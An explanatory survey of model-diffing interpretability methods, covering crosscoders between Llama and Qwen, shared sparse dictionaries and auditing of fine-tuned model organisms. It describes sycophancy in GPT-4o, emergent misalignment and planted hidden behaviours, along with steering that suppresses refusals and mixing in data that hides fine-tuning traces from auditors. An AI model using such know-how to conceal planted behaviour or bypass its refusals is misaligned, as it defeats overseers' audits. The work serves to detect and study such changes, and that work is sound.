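| Qwen3-8B | 5,929 | 5,129 | 251 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 5,178 | 4,133 | 351 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 6,505 | 5,376 | 185 | 1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 6,532 | 5,455 | 276 | 2 |

The eight named latents come from about 20,000 interpretable ones. Most of the flagged latents concern ordinary safety topics. For example, 141 of Llama's 351 flagged latents relate to sexual content and 96 to violence.

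**Chinese government alignment.** Qwen normally refuses to discuss the events of June 4, 1989. When the researchers subtracted this latent's decoder vector, Qwen's answer described the protests and their violent suppression. When they added the vector, the answer described the government's actions as aimed at social stability. On 30 questions about sensitive topics in China, steering shifted the answers in the expected direction without making them incoherent, while the corresponding steering barely affected Llama. The latent is named for these effects, while its automated label describes the text that activates it, which is about human rights, dissent and the persecution of activists. Three narrower latents, for Hong Kong, Taiwan and Chinese lending abroad, made Qwen bring up official positions when asked what was on its mind.

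**American exceptionalism.** When asked which nation is the pinnacle of human achievement, Llama listed Singapore, Norway, Switzerland, Finland and Canada. When the researchers added the latent at half its highest natural strength, Llama put the United States first in economic power, human rights, quality of life and four other categories. Subtracting the latent had no clear effect. To test whether the latent represented national pride in general, the researchers asked the steered model to describe China, India and Italy, and it talked about the United States instead. This effect required four to ten times the highest natural strength, and the answers became very repetitive.

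**Copyright refusal.** GPT-OSS-20B refuses to reproduce the opening of a Harry Potter book. Strong negative steering with one latent stopped such refusals, but the answers became much less coherent and the supposed quotations were mostly invented. Positive steering made the model cite copyright when refusing to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. The latent therefore affects whether the model refuses, not what it can recall. Corresponding steering had almost no effect on the DeepSeek model. Steering with GPT-OSS-20B's other named latent makes the model call itself ChatGPT, but only at strengths that also damage its answers.

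The copyright latent is the best evidence that the method can reveal something unexpected. Jiralerspong and Bricken had expected to find political censorship because of earlier research, but they had not known about the difference in copyright refusals. The government-alignment latent in the DeepSeek model is weaker confirmation than it seems, because that model is built on Qwen3-8B's base model and may have inherited the direction from it.

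To see whether the findings depend on the training run, the researchers trained the Llama and Qwen DFC five times, with three seeds at the 5 percent partition size and one run each at 1 and 3 percent. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) reports that a latent for Chinese government alignment appeared in all five runs and one for American exceptionalism in four. The narrower Qwen latents appeared in only two or three. These counts seem to depend on matching the latents' labels, which vary. In one run, the latent counted as government alignment was labeled as concerning authoritarian governments and censorship in general, with no mention of China. The standard crosscoder had a similar latent, but it ranked only 1,898th by relative decoder norm.

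### Does the other model lack the concept?

All eight named latents have the maximum exclusivity score. Jiralerspong and Bricken claim only that Qwen has a direction for alignment with the Chinese government that has no direct linear counterpart in Llama. They don't conclude that Llama lacks the concept, and they don't say whether deliberate training or the training data produced the direction. Anthropic comes close to saying Llama lacks the concept when it calls the feature "absent in the American models".

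The paper's own results show that a latent exclusive to one model doesn't mean the other model lacks the concept. Both reserved partitions contain latents for hacking, sexual content, violence, manipulation and attempts to bypass safety rules. By that reasoning, both models would lack these concepts, yet both refuse similar harmful requests. A random sample of latents with the maximum score also includes Llama latents for hiking trails and severe winter weather, and Qwen latents for leap years and the web framework Django. It is implausible that Qwen has no concept of severe winter weather.

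A model can represent everything relevant and still have no linear counterpart. Suppose $x$ is 1 for texts about China and 0 otherwise, and $y$ is 1 for texts in an official tone. Model A has a direction for each property and a third direction, $k$, for texts with both. Model B has only the first two:

$$h^A = x\,a_1 + y\,a_2 + xy\,k, \qquad h^B = x\,b_1 + y\,b_2 .$$

If A's three directions are independent, the map that sends $a_1$ to $b_1$, $a_2$ to $b_2$ and $k$ to zero predicts B's activations perfectly. Steering B with the mapped version of $k$ then does nothing, so the latent looks fully exclusive to A. But B still represents both properties, and a later layer could combine them.

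Barez and colleagues give the same warning about features that seem to appear during fine-tuning. A feature's apparent absence from a model doesn't mean the model lacks representations that could steer it toward the behavior. Researchers could test Llama more directly by averaging its activations on answers that support the Chinese government and on answers that criticize it, then steering with the difference between the averages. If Llama then defended government positions, it would have a usable direction of its own that the crosscoder and the linear map had failed to connect with Qwen's. Jiralerspong and Bricken do not report such a test, so their evidence supports only the narrower claim that one direction at one layer changes Qwen's behavior and its translation doesn't change Llama's.

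### A mixture-of-experts model and a dense one

Llama and Qwen differ in their training data and fine-tuning as well as their architecture, so the comparison can't show which of these caused a given difference. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati, 2026) isolated the effect of architecture by training a mixture-of-experts model and a dense model on the same billion tokens of scientific papers, code and children's-style stories. Both models had five layers and used the same number of parameters per token.

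A standard crosscoder classified many latents as shared, although the cosine between their two decoder vectors was near zero. Chaudhari and colleagues took this as a sign that the crosscoder overestimates what the models share. But the models started from different random weights, so their coordinates are unrelated, and even a perfectly shared concept would normally have a cosine near zero. As a remedy, the researchers added designated shared features, which use one decoder vector for both models. This suits a model and its fine-tuned copy, but it assumes a common set of axes, which these models have no reason to have. The shared latents outside the designated group still had low cosines, and some pairs of decoder vectors pointed in opposite directions.

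The best crosscoder explained about 87 percent of the variance. It had 910 latents exclusive to the mixture-of-experts model, 3,226 exclusive to the dense model and 18,940 shared. Relative decoder norms form three separate clusters when base and chat models are compared, but they didn't here, so the counts depend heavily on the cutoffs. A latent counted as exclusive if its relative norm was below 0.3 or above 0.7, which allows the weaker decoder vector to be up to 60 percent as long as the stronger one.

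Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that the mixture-of-experts model has fewer features and that these features are more specialized. The model may have fewer features, but the claim about specialization has little support, because the latents exclusive to that model were active more often than shared ones, and the researchers did not examine what any of the latents respond to. In the comparisons by Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, frequently active exclusive latents tended to combine several unrelated meanings.

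### What each stage passes on

| Stage in the DFC comparisons | Passed on | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Align and scale activations | 100 million pairs of vectors | Template tokens and positions inside words drop out |
| Train the DFC | 131,072 latents, with 5 percent reserved for each model | Shared concepts fill reserved places |
| Transfer persona vectors | Evidence that shared latents are paired sensibly | Reserved latents remain untested |
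| Label and flag | 185 to 351 latents per model | Differences that don't sound harmful drop out |
| Steer | Eight named latents | Subtle effects drop out |
| Score exclusivity | A score from 1 to 5 | A poor map makes a shared concept look exclusive |

Jiralerspong and Bricken present the method as a way to screen for differences that need further checks, and say that most of the exclusive latents don't correspond to meaningful differences in behavior. Anthropic suggests using it to monitor model updates, and mentions the April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. The published comparisons don't yet support that use. An updated model is usually a further-trained copy of the previous one, and in preliminary experiments on base and fine-tuned models, the researchers found the mirror features that had been a problem in earlier crosscoders.

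## Sharing one dictionary among several models or checkpoints

Jiralerspong and Bricken reserved latents for each model to find differences. Other researchers want a dictionary in which latent 500 means the same thing in every model, so they can label it once for all of them. A crosscoder's shared latents nearly provide this, but its encoder needs every model's activations, so studying one model means running all the others on the same text. Three newer designs give each model its own encoder and decoder, and they differ in how they make the encoders number their latents the same way.

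### Three ways to fix the numbering

The design of Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, picks one model $i$ at random for each batch of images. That model's encoder produces a sparse code $Z^{(i)}$, and every model's decoder $D^{(j)}$ has to rebuild its own model's activations $A^{(j)}$ from it. The loss is the total error,

$$\sum_{j=1}^{M}\big\|A^{(j)} - Z^{(i)}D^{(j)}\big\|_F ,$$

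and each step updates only the chosen model's encoder and decoder. Suppose decoder vector 500 in model B rebuilds what B computes for dogs. When model A is the one encoding, A's encoder can lower the error by activating latent 500 on dogs too. Encoding with every model at every step would take too much memory, and training on one random encoder and decoder at a time was slow to converge.

Thasarathan and colleagues trained this autoencoder on the final layers of DINOv2, SigLIP and a vision transformer. Its latents ranged from colors and curves to animal haunches and the faces of crowds. Latents shared by more of the models tended to be more important. Because the models share one numbering of latents, the researchers could also search for the image that most strongly activates latent $k$ in each model and compare the images.

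The universal autoencoder passes the same activations to every decoder, although a concept may be strong in one model and weak in another on the same image. *SPARC* (2025) lets these strengths differ. It combines the encoder outputs of all the models, selects the $k$ latents with the highest combined values, and activates only those latents in every model. Each model uses its own activations for them.

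Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, identify two weaknesses in SPARC. It first rescales every activation vector to length 1, which discards the vector's size. It also uses all the models to select latents, so reconstruction gets worse when only one model is available. Their design, for language models, rescales only the values used for selection, and half the time during training it selects each model's latents using that model alone.

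### How SharedSAE selects latents

At each position in the text, model $m$'s encoder computes a list of nonnegative activations $a_m$, with one entry per latent. The set $I$ of active latents is

$$I = \begin{cases}\mathrm{TopK}\left(\displaystyle\sum_{m=1}^{N}\frac{a_m}{\|a_m\|+\epsilon}\right) & \text{with probability } 1-p,\\[2.5ex] \mathrm{TopK}(a_u)\ \text{for one random model } u & \text{with probability } p,\end{cases}$$

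where $p = 0.5$ and the tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Ognev and colleagues call each model's contribution to the sum its vote.

Suppose two models share three latents, and only one latent can be active. Model A's activations are (4, 3, 0), and model B, which works on a much larger scale, has (0, 600, 800). The plain sum is (4, 603, 800), so latent 3 is selected. Its activation in model A is 0, which leaves A's code empty. Dividing each model's activations by their Euclidean norm (5 for A and 1,000 for B) gives (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8), which add up to (0.8, 1.2, 0.8). Latent 2 is now selected, and it is active in both models. The normalization affects only the selection, so A and B keep their original activations of 3 and 600.

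This problem arises for the four models in the study, whose typical activation vectors differ in length by three orders of magnitude. In a smaller trial, normalization reduced Gemma's share of the vote from 93 percent to 25 percent, the same as each of the other models. Reconstruction was affected less. Without normalization, the shared dictionary still explained 90 to 92 percent as much variance in the other three models as an SAE trained on each model alone, and 96 percent as much in Gemma.

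The loss also requires each model's code to work in the other models' decoders:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_m E(x_m,\hat x_m) + \frac{\lambda}{N(N-1)}\sum_{m\neq m'} E(x_{m'},\hat x_{m\to m'}) + \frac{1}{32}\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}, \qquad E(x,\hat x)=\frac{\|x-\hat x\|^2}{\|x\|^2}.$$

The first sum measures how well each model's code rebuilds that model's own activations. In the second sum, $\hat x_{m\to m'}$ is model $m$'s code decoded with the decoder of model $m'$, and $\lambda$ is 1. The final term revives unused latents. Before decoding, the method multiplies the code by the ratio of the two models' encoder output lengths. In the example, the ratio is 1,000/5 = 200, which turns A's activation of 3 into 600, the same as B's. Someone running only model A doesn't know B's length, so a learned constant for each model replaces it.

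Setting $\lambda = 0$ hardly changed each model's own reconstruction, but it reduced the variance explained by another model's code from 0.60 to 0.04. The median correlation between models' activations for the same latent fell only from 0.87 to 0.70, so a fairly high correlation doesn't guarantee that one model's code can replace another's. Removing the training on selection by a single model lowered Gemma's score when selecting alone from 0.73 to 0.16.

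### The test on four language models

The main experiment used Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B, OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, all base models with different tokenizers. Ognev and colleagues extended Jiralerspong and Bricken's token alignment from two models to four and collected 4 million positions from educational web pages. Every dictionary had 32,768 latents, with 128 active per position. The averages over the four models were:

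| Design | Variance explained | Prediction loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| A dedicated SAE for each model | 0.831 | 0.963 |
| SharedSAE, one model selecting | 0.803 | 0.957 |
| SharedSAE, all models selecting | 0.799 | not reported |
| Universal SAE | 0.760 | 0.925 |
| SPARC, one model selecting | 0.613 | 0.770 |
| SPARC, all models selecting | 0.732 | not reported |
| Crosscoder | 0.574 | 0.882 |

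The right-hand column gives a score for the model's predictions when the reconstruction replaces its activations. A score of 1 means the predictions are as good as with the original activations, and 0 means they are no better than with the average activation vector at every position.

SharedSAE explains 96.6 percent as much variance as the dedicated SAEs do. One set of 32,768 feature descriptions could serve all four models, which would reduce the labeling work. Sharing doesn't reduce the number of parameters, because each model still has a full encoder and decoder.

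Much of SharedSAE's lead over SPARC and the crosscoder comes from Gemma, where SPARC explains only 0.251 of the variance (with Gemma selecting alone) and the crosscoder 0.233. Averaged over the other three models, SharedSAE explains 0.80, SPARC 0.73 and the crosscoder 0.69. Ognev and colleagues also did their own adaptations of the universal autoencoder and SPARC, which were developed outside language modeling. The comparison is good evidence that mismatched scales can ruin a shared dictionary, but weaker evidence about how the designs rank when the scales are similar.

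### Agreement that the selection rule creates

When the models select latents jointly, some agreement between them is automatic. A latent outside the selected set has zero activation in every model, so its activations match across models on most tokens even if the models have nothing in common.

Suppose the joint rule selects a latent on 1 percent of tokens. On those tokens, its activation in each of two models is either 1 or 3, chosen by independent coin flips. The sizes are unrelated, yet over all tokens the two sets of activations correlate at 0.80, because both are zero on the same 99 percent. Ognev and colleagues therefore repeated their measurements with each model selecting alone. The median correlations were:

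| Dictionary | Joint selection | Each model alone |
|---|---|---|
| SPARC | 0.937 | 0.000 |
| SharedSAE | 0.901 | 0.785 |
| Separate SAEs, latents matched afterwards | does not apply | 0.428 |

SPARC did less badly than its median correlation of zero suggests. Although the four models selected latents separately, they still shared 49 of 128 at a typical token, compared with 59 for SharedSAE. Gemma used only about 7,700 of SPARC's latents, while OLMo used about 31,000. Pairs that included Gemma correlated at 0.74 to 0.77 on this smaller set. The other pairs had a median of zero because their median included thousands of rarely active latents on which the models did not agree.

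As a control for seed dependence, the researchers matched two SAEs trained on the same Qwen model with different seeds and got a median of 0.770. This makes SharedSAE's 0.785 more impressive, because agreement between models in the shared dictionary was about as high as agreement between two separate dictionaries for one model. The control covers only one pair of seeds, however. SharedSAE's result also held up on Wikipedia articles, with a median of 0.72.

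Selection alone doesn't make the test fully independent, because the loss still trained the encoders to produce interchangeable codes. That is fine if the aim is a common vocabulary, but it makes agreement between the codes weaker evidence that the models already had the same features. An encoder, like RSVC's regression, can read out information for which the model has no single matching feature. The decoder vectors, which the loss doesn't directly train to have a similar geometry, agreed less. Their SVCCA score on the latents that all four models used was 0.34, compared with 0.17 for shuffled pairs.

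The same training makes the dictionary unsuitable for finding differences between the models. About 1,100 latents at first seemed specific to one model. When Ognev and colleagues removed the selection step and examined the least correlated of these, they found only 24 that responded in a single model, 21 of them in Gemma. This count depends heavily on what the design rewards, so it doesn't show that the models barely differ.

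### Do labels and effects carry over?

To test reuse, the researchers wrote one label for each of 100 sampled latents and scored it on every model. About 17 percent of the latents had a clear label, meaning one that scored 0.9 or more in at least one model, and those labels averaged 0.85 across all four models. This suggests that a good label usually transfers, but most latents had no good label. Most latents in dedicated SAEs also lacked one under this procedure.

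In a separate test, each latent was labeled four times, once from each model's top examples, without reference to the other labels. For 88 of 90 latents, the four labels described the same concept. The sample favored agreement because the researchers had chosen latents that many models used and whose activations agreed. Elsewhere in the dictionary, one of the clearest cases is latent 8319, which responds to the word "free" and activates most strongly at the same 15 positions in all four models.

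The latents' effects agreed less across models than their labels did. Ognev and colleagues added a latent's decoder vector to each model and listed the 30 tokens whose scores rose most. The median overlap between two models was 0.19, compared with zero for mismatched latents. This is a lower bound on agreement because two models can promote different tokens for the same subject. For example, a geology latent promoted "sedimentary" in Gemma but Chinese geology words in Qwen.

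Steering with 12 latents gave similar results. At twice a latent's usual strong activation, its concept appeared in an additional 30 to 42 percent of continuations, but the text became noticeably less coherent. Random latents had almost no effect. Latents for broad topics such as religion or nutrition often worked, while those for month names or citation years never did in any model. A shared label is therefore a reasonable guide to what activates a latent in another model, but the latent's effect there needs a separate test.

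### Attaching a new model

A common numbering would be of limited use if every new model required retraining and relabeling the dictionary. To avoid this, Ognev and colleagues freeze everything belonging to the original models and train only an encoder, a decoder and constant terms for the new one. For each position, the original models' joint selection determines which latents the new model should use. Half the time during training, the new model selects its own latents instead, so that it learns to do so without the original models.

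They first left out each of the four models in turn and attached it to a dictionary trained on the other three. On average, the attached model reached 97.9 percent of the variance explained by its dedicated SAE, and its activations correlated with the original models' as strongly as if the dictionary had been trained on all four from the start. Each run took less than an hour on one GPU. Fitting a linear map from Gemma's activations to another model's and using that model's encoder and decoder reached only 69 percent.

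The method also worked for models unlike the original four. Qwen3.5-2B, which replaces ordinary attention with a linear version that takes less compute in three of every four blocks, reached 97 percent, compared with about 43 percent without training in selecting alone. Hunyuan-1.8B, from another company, and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the chat version of one of the original four, both matched their dedicated SAEs.

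Chat training may have added features despite the result for the chat model. The text came from web pages, which contain few of the user requests and template tokens that were important in the comparison of Gemma's base and chat versions. A frozen dictionary, like an SAE trained before fine-tuning, also has no latent for a direction that only the new model uses.

### A common space, and the objection to shared numbers

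Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, map vectors from different language models into a common space before applying an autoencoder. Each model has a linear adapter into this 3,072-dimensional space and another adapter back out, with two small shared networks in between. Training rewards accurate reconstruction within and between models, and placing different models' vectors for the same text closer together than vectors for different texts. The researchers then train one ordinary TopK SAE on vectors in the common space, pooled from four models. Each latent has the same encoder weights and decoder vector for all four, so latents don't need to be matched across models.

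With 32 active latents per position, the active sets of two models had an average Jaccard overlap (the number of latents in both sets divided by the number in either) of about 0.6, or about 24 of the 32 latents in common. The overlap was the same for OLMo-2-7B, which the researchers did not use to train the SAE and attached only after freezing the common space. Attaching it with 10,000 text positions worked almost as well as with 100,000. Linear classifiers trained in the common space on the four original models, for properties such as toxicity or refusal, were almost as accurate on OLMo.

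These results apply to models that passed a screening test. Before training, Kim and colleagues fitted a linear map from each candidate to a reference Llama model and checked how often the map picked out the matching text among 4,096. Candidates scored either at least 90 percent or at most 5 percent, and the study used only the high scorers. Mapping into the common space can also lose information before it reaches the SAE. OLMo's vectors have 4,096 dimensions, and mapping them into the space and back preserved only 73 percent of their variance.

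Zhu and Luo (2026), in *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, object that the universal autoencoder and SPARC align only the index numbers of latents. Latent 500 still has a separate decoder vector in each model, so the models share a numbering but no actual dictionary. Their alternative, tested on image models, first passes each model's activations through a fixed random projection, so that all the vectors have the same number of dimensions. One encoder, the same for every model, then turns them into codes. A learned gate $g_j$ between 0 and 1 divides each latent's activation between a shared dictionary $D^{\text{sh}}$ and a private one $D_i^{\text{pr}}$:

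$$a'_i \approx (z_i \odot g)\,D^{\text{sh}} + \big(z_i \odot (1-g)\big)\,D_i^{\text{pr}} .$$

Here $a'_i$ is model $i$'s projected activation vector, $z_i$ is its code, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The loss rewards good reconstruction from both dictionaries together and from the shared one alone, similar codes across models, and gates close to 0 or 1.

On a vision transformer, SigLIP, and DINOv2, the two dictionaries together explained 0.60 of the variance, and the shared one alone explained 0.54. Zhu and Luo compare the 0.54 with scores of 0.20 for the universal autoencoder and 0.41 for SPARC, but those scores come from the harder task of rebuilding one model's activations from another model's code. The shared dictionary rebuilds each model's activations from that model's own code. Zhu and Luo acknowledge that no exact comparison is possible. The universal autoencoder's score for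 reconstruction from a model's own code is more comparable, and at 0.61 it is about equal to their 0.60.

Their description of the earlier designs is accurate, but separate decoder vectors are not necessarily a flaw, since a common index is enough for reusing labels. A single shared vector can also fit both models poorly, because random projections don't align their coordinates. If the directions for "dog" in two models are perpendicular after projection, the best single vector for both lies halfway between them and captures only half the squared length of each. The shared dictionary could avoid this loss by using a different latent for each model, but then the latents would no longer be shared.

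The researchers attached CLIP by training a linear adapter and a private dictionary. The full system explained 0.83 of the variance, but the shared dictionary accounted for only about 0.50, so much of what the system captured about CLIP was outside it.

### Following one model through pretraining

Checkpoints are copies of a model saved during training. They have the same tokenizer and dimensions, and each develops from the one before. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, used crosscoders to see which features appear, persist or vanish across checkpoints. Each crosscoder covers two or three checkpoints, has 16,384 latents and is trained with an L1 penalty.

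They studied three models with about a billion parameters. To choose checkpoints, they looked for jumps in accuracy on subject–verb agreement (choosing "are" rather than "is" after a plural subject) and for changes in the middle layer's activations.

| Model | Tokens seen at the chosen checkpoints |
|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion, 286 billion |
| OLMo-1B | 2 billion, 4 billion, 33 billion, 3 trillion |
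| BLOOM-1B | 550 million, 6 billion, 55 billion, 341 billion |

Relative decoder norms can sort the latents by checkpoint, but they give no indication of which latents help with agreement. Bayazit and colleagues therefore estimate each latent's indirect effect, the change in a model's preference for the wrong answer when the latent's activation is set to zero:

$$m(x) = \log p(\text{wrong}\mid x) - \log p(\text{correct}\mid x), \qquad \mathrm{IE} = m_{\text{latent removed}}(x) - m(x).$$

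Suppose a checkpoint gives "are" a probability of 0.8 and "is" 0.1, and removing a latent changes these to 0.4 and 0.2. The wrong answer was one eighth as likely as the correct one and is now half as likely, so the indirect effect is $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$. A positive value means that the latent supports the correct answer. The relative indirect effect then compares the checkpoints:

$$\mathrm{RelIE}_c = \frac{|\mathrm{IE}_c|}{\sum_{c'}|\mathrm{IE}_{c'}|}.$$

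Effects of 0.2, 0.8 and 1.0 at three checkpoints give scores of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. The formula ignores signs, so a latent that helps at one checkpoint and hurts equally at another gets the same scores as one that helps equally at both. The researchers also approximate the effects from gradients instead of removing each latent, and they acknowledge that this doesn't strictly guarantee a causal relationship.

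In Pythia, many of the important latents at 1 billion tokens detected particular pieces of words, such as "-ans" in "vans". More general latents became important later:

| What the latent responds to | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word piece "-ans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
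| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Accuracy on the task barely changed after 4 billion tokens, but the latents the model used for it did change. OLMo showed a similar trend over a longer period.

BLOOM, a model trained on many languages, gradually came to use the same latents for several of them. After 6 billion tokens of training, it had a separate latent for the main verb in English. Latents shared across languages included one for words meaning "boss", such as "jefe" in Spanish and "chefe" in Portuguese, and one for relative pronouns. For English, French, Spanish and Portuguese, the overlap between the ten most important latents per language dipped slightly at 55 billion tokens, then rose clearly by 341 billion. Hindi and Arabic shared fewer latents with the other languages, and most of those Hindi shared were for punctuation.

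The broad pattern is plausible and appears in more than one model. The details depend on a few hand-labeled latents, one grammatical task and the choice of checkpoints. The L1 penalty can also make a shared concept look specific to one checkpoint, through shrinkage and decoupling. The causal score doesn't correct for this. If the penalty shrinks a latent's decoder vector to zero at one checkpoint, the latent's indirect effect there is also zero, even if the model still uses the concept.

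### What each stage passes on

| Stage | SharedSAE | Checkpoint crosscoders |
|---|---|---|
| Collect activations | Vectors from four models at matching text positions | Vectors from two or three checkpoints on the model's own training data |
| Extract and pair candidates | One numbering, with separate activations and decoder vectors | One activation per latent, with a decoder vector for each checkpoint |
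| Select | Latents that several models use | The ten latents with the largest effects at each checkpoint |
| Label | One description for all models | A description written by hand from top examples |
| Test | Steering and promoted tokens in each model | Estimated effects on subject–verb agreement |

The single activation also limits what the crosscoder can show about how features develop during training. If a latent for "-ans" gradually broadened into one for plural nouns, it would be active on different tokens at different checkpoints, which one shared activation can't express. The crosscoder would probably represent the change as one latent fading while another appeared, just as if the model had replaced the feature. Separate activations for each checkpoint, as in SharedSAE, could distinguish the two cases, provided the selection rule didn't force the same latents to be active at every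 checkpoint.

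## Testing the methods on fine-tunes with known changes

The comparison of Llama and Qwen had no known answer to check against, and the artificial concepts used to test the DFC were much simpler than a real model's activations. Model organisms are a compromise. Researchers fine-tune a real language model to have a particular behavior, then check whether a diffing method can find the behavior without being told what it is. Most of the tests below use four kinds:

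| Organism | Fine-tuning data | What a method should find |
|---|---|---|
| False facts | Synthetic documents that present false claims as true | The claims, such as that bakers recommend a 450°F oven for cakes |
| Emergent misalignment | Bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports | The subject, and the broader malice that OpenAI also produced in GPT-4o |
| Subliminal learning | Sequences of numbers | A preference for cats |
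| Taboo | A guessing game in which the model hides a word | The game and the word |

### Reading an average activation difference

Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, train no dictionary at all. They run 10,000 texts unrelated to the fine-tuning through both versions of a model. At the middle layer, they average the difference between the two activation vectors, separately for each of the first five token positions $j$:

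$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big(h_j^{\text{fine-tuned}}(x_n) - h_j^{\text{original}}(x_n)\Big), \qquad N = 10{,}000 .$$

Averaging the differences keeps what fine-tuning adds to every text and cancels most of what varies. Suppose the difference on each of 10,000 texts is a constant vector of length 1 plus a random vector of length 10. In the average, the random part shrinks to about $10/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.1$, so the constant part stands out. But a behavior that shifts the activations by 10 on one text in 1,000 adds 0.01 to the average, well below the remaining noise. The method is therefore suited to changes that affect all text, not to behavior that a rare trigger switches on.

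The researchers interpret $\bar\delta_j$ by translating it into tokens in two ways. The logit lens applies the model's final normalization and output matrix directly to the vector, skipping the remaining layers, and lists the tokens with the highest scores. Patchscope also uses the remaining layers. It gives the model a prompt in which each word is followed by a copy of itself, as in "red → red", and replaces the activation at the last token with a scaled copy of $\bar\delta_j$. The model then tends to continue the pattern with a token that matches the inserted vector. For the organism trained on numbers, the ten most likely tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

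Patchscope worked better than the logit lens. At the best position for each model, 20 to 80 percent of Patchscope's top 20 tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning, as judged by a language model given a description of the fine-tuning.

The researchers also steer the fine-tuned model with $\bar\delta_j$ while it answers 20 unrelated prompts, at the largest strength that keeps the text coherent. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model trained on numbers brings up "cat coffee", and one trained on risky financial advice promotes high-growth stocks. The researchers call the combination of token lists and steering the Activation Difference Lens (ADL).

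### An agent that guesses the training objective

Someone who knows what a model was fine-tuned on can easily read that into a list of tokens. Minder and colleagues therefore asked an agent based on GPT-5, which had no information about the fine-tuning data, to describe what the model had learned from fine-tuning. The agent received the token lists and, for each of the 20 prompts, one steered and one unsteered answer. In one version, it could also test its ideas by sending up to five prompts to both models.

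GPT-5 mini graded each description from 1 to 5 using the true objective and a rubric for each kind of organism. A 1 means nothing was correct. For false facts, naming the general topic gets a 2, and higher grades require specific claims. For emergent misalignment, a description must identify either the subject or the fact that the advice is bad to get a 2. For Taboo, it must identify both the game and the hidden word to get a 5.

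The test covered 33 model organisms built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters: 20 with false facts, six with emergent misalignment, six for the game Taboo and one for subliminal learning. Agents without access to the models' internals received ordinary answers to the same 20 prompts and could send up to 50 more prompts.

| Agent | Extra prompts allowed | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
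|---|---|---|---|
| With ADL | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With ADL | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Without internal access | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The 1% figure probably counts individual runs, since 1% of 33 organisms is less than one organism. Replacing GPT-5 with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent, or using different graders, made no credible difference. The agents without internal access did well on Taboo because the Taboo models openly reveal that they are playing the game.

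The 91 percent shows that the agent usually found the general subject. It found most of the details much less often, and the details would matter more to an auditor. For example, an auditor who knew that a model was trained on medical text would still need to know which false claims it learned.

### Why the traces are so strong

Minder and colleagues suspected overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by representing cakes at every token, whatever the text is about. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned activation that lies along $\bar\delta$ with the corresponding part from the original model:

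$$\tilde h = P\,h^{\text{original}} + (I-P)\,h^{\text{fine-tuned}}, \qquad P = \frac{\bar\delta\,\bar\delta^\top}{\|\bar\delta\|^2}.$$

Suppose $\bar\delta$ points along the first axis, the original activation is (1, 2), and the fine-tuned one is (4, 3). The replacement then gives (1, 3). On the fine-tuning data, this replacement raised the prediction loss in all three models, so the constant shift had been helping prediction there. On ordinary text, it lowered the loss in the Qwen and Llama models, as one would expect from overfitting. In Gemma 3 1B, it raised the loss slightly on ordinary text, but replacing unrelated directions had a similar effect.

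Broader training left much weaker traces. ADL found little or nothing in ordinary chat training, and only partial traces in models adapted to a specialized domain. The researchers also compared some of the false-fact organisms with the base models from before chat training, so the difference included both the chat training and the false facts. The agent identified the planted subject about as well as in the earlier tests, which means the narrow fine-tuning had left a clearer trace in these models than the chat training had.

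This is a problem for model organisms in general. A diffing method may succeed on them by detecting a side effect of how researchers made them, and then fail on an ordinary model update, where the training data covers many subjects.

Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data reduces the problem. The researchers kept 40,000 documents containing false facts and added up to 80,000 ordinary web texts. Adding only 4,000 weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of each, no agent averaged a grade above 2.

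However, the models learned the false facts less well. In Llama 3.2 1B, adding 4,000 texts removed the measurable trace but clearly weakened the planted beliefs. The trade-off was much milder in the other two models. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible without losing the planted behavior, and warn that narrow fine-tuning may leave other artifacts that they have not found.

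### Adding the difference to a crosscoder's loss

A standard crosscoder can miss a narrow change because the change hardly affects the reconstruction error. Suppose the original model's activation is (10, 0) and the fine-tuned one is (10, 1). A dictionary that reconstructs only the first coordinate accounts for 200 of the total squared length of 201, or 99.5 percent, but misses everything that fine-tuning changed.

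For their Delta-Crosscoder, Kassem and colleagues add a second loss term that measures how well the dictionary rebuilds the difference between the original activation $a$ and the fine-tuned activation $b$:

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \Big\|(b-a) - \sum_{i\in I_\Delta} z_i\big(d_i^{\text{fine-tuned}} - d_i^{\text{original}}\big)\Big\|^2 .$$

In the example, $b-a$ is (0, 1), so the dictionary that rebuilds only the first coordinate captures none of it. The sum covers only the non-shared latents, $I_\Delta$, which make up 80 percent of the dictionary. The other 20 percent hold what the models have in common and can't be used to explain the difference. Unlike a diff-SAE, the method also reconstructs the original activations.

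The researchers choose the training text to make differences larger. They collect answers to 200,000 general prompts, half from the original model and half from the fine-tuned one, and run every answer through both models. A misaligned model's answers are more likely than random web text to show what the fine-tuning changed. By default, the training mixture also includes the fine-tuning data, which an auditor often won't have. Kassem and colleagues report that leaving it out did not change the results qualitatively.

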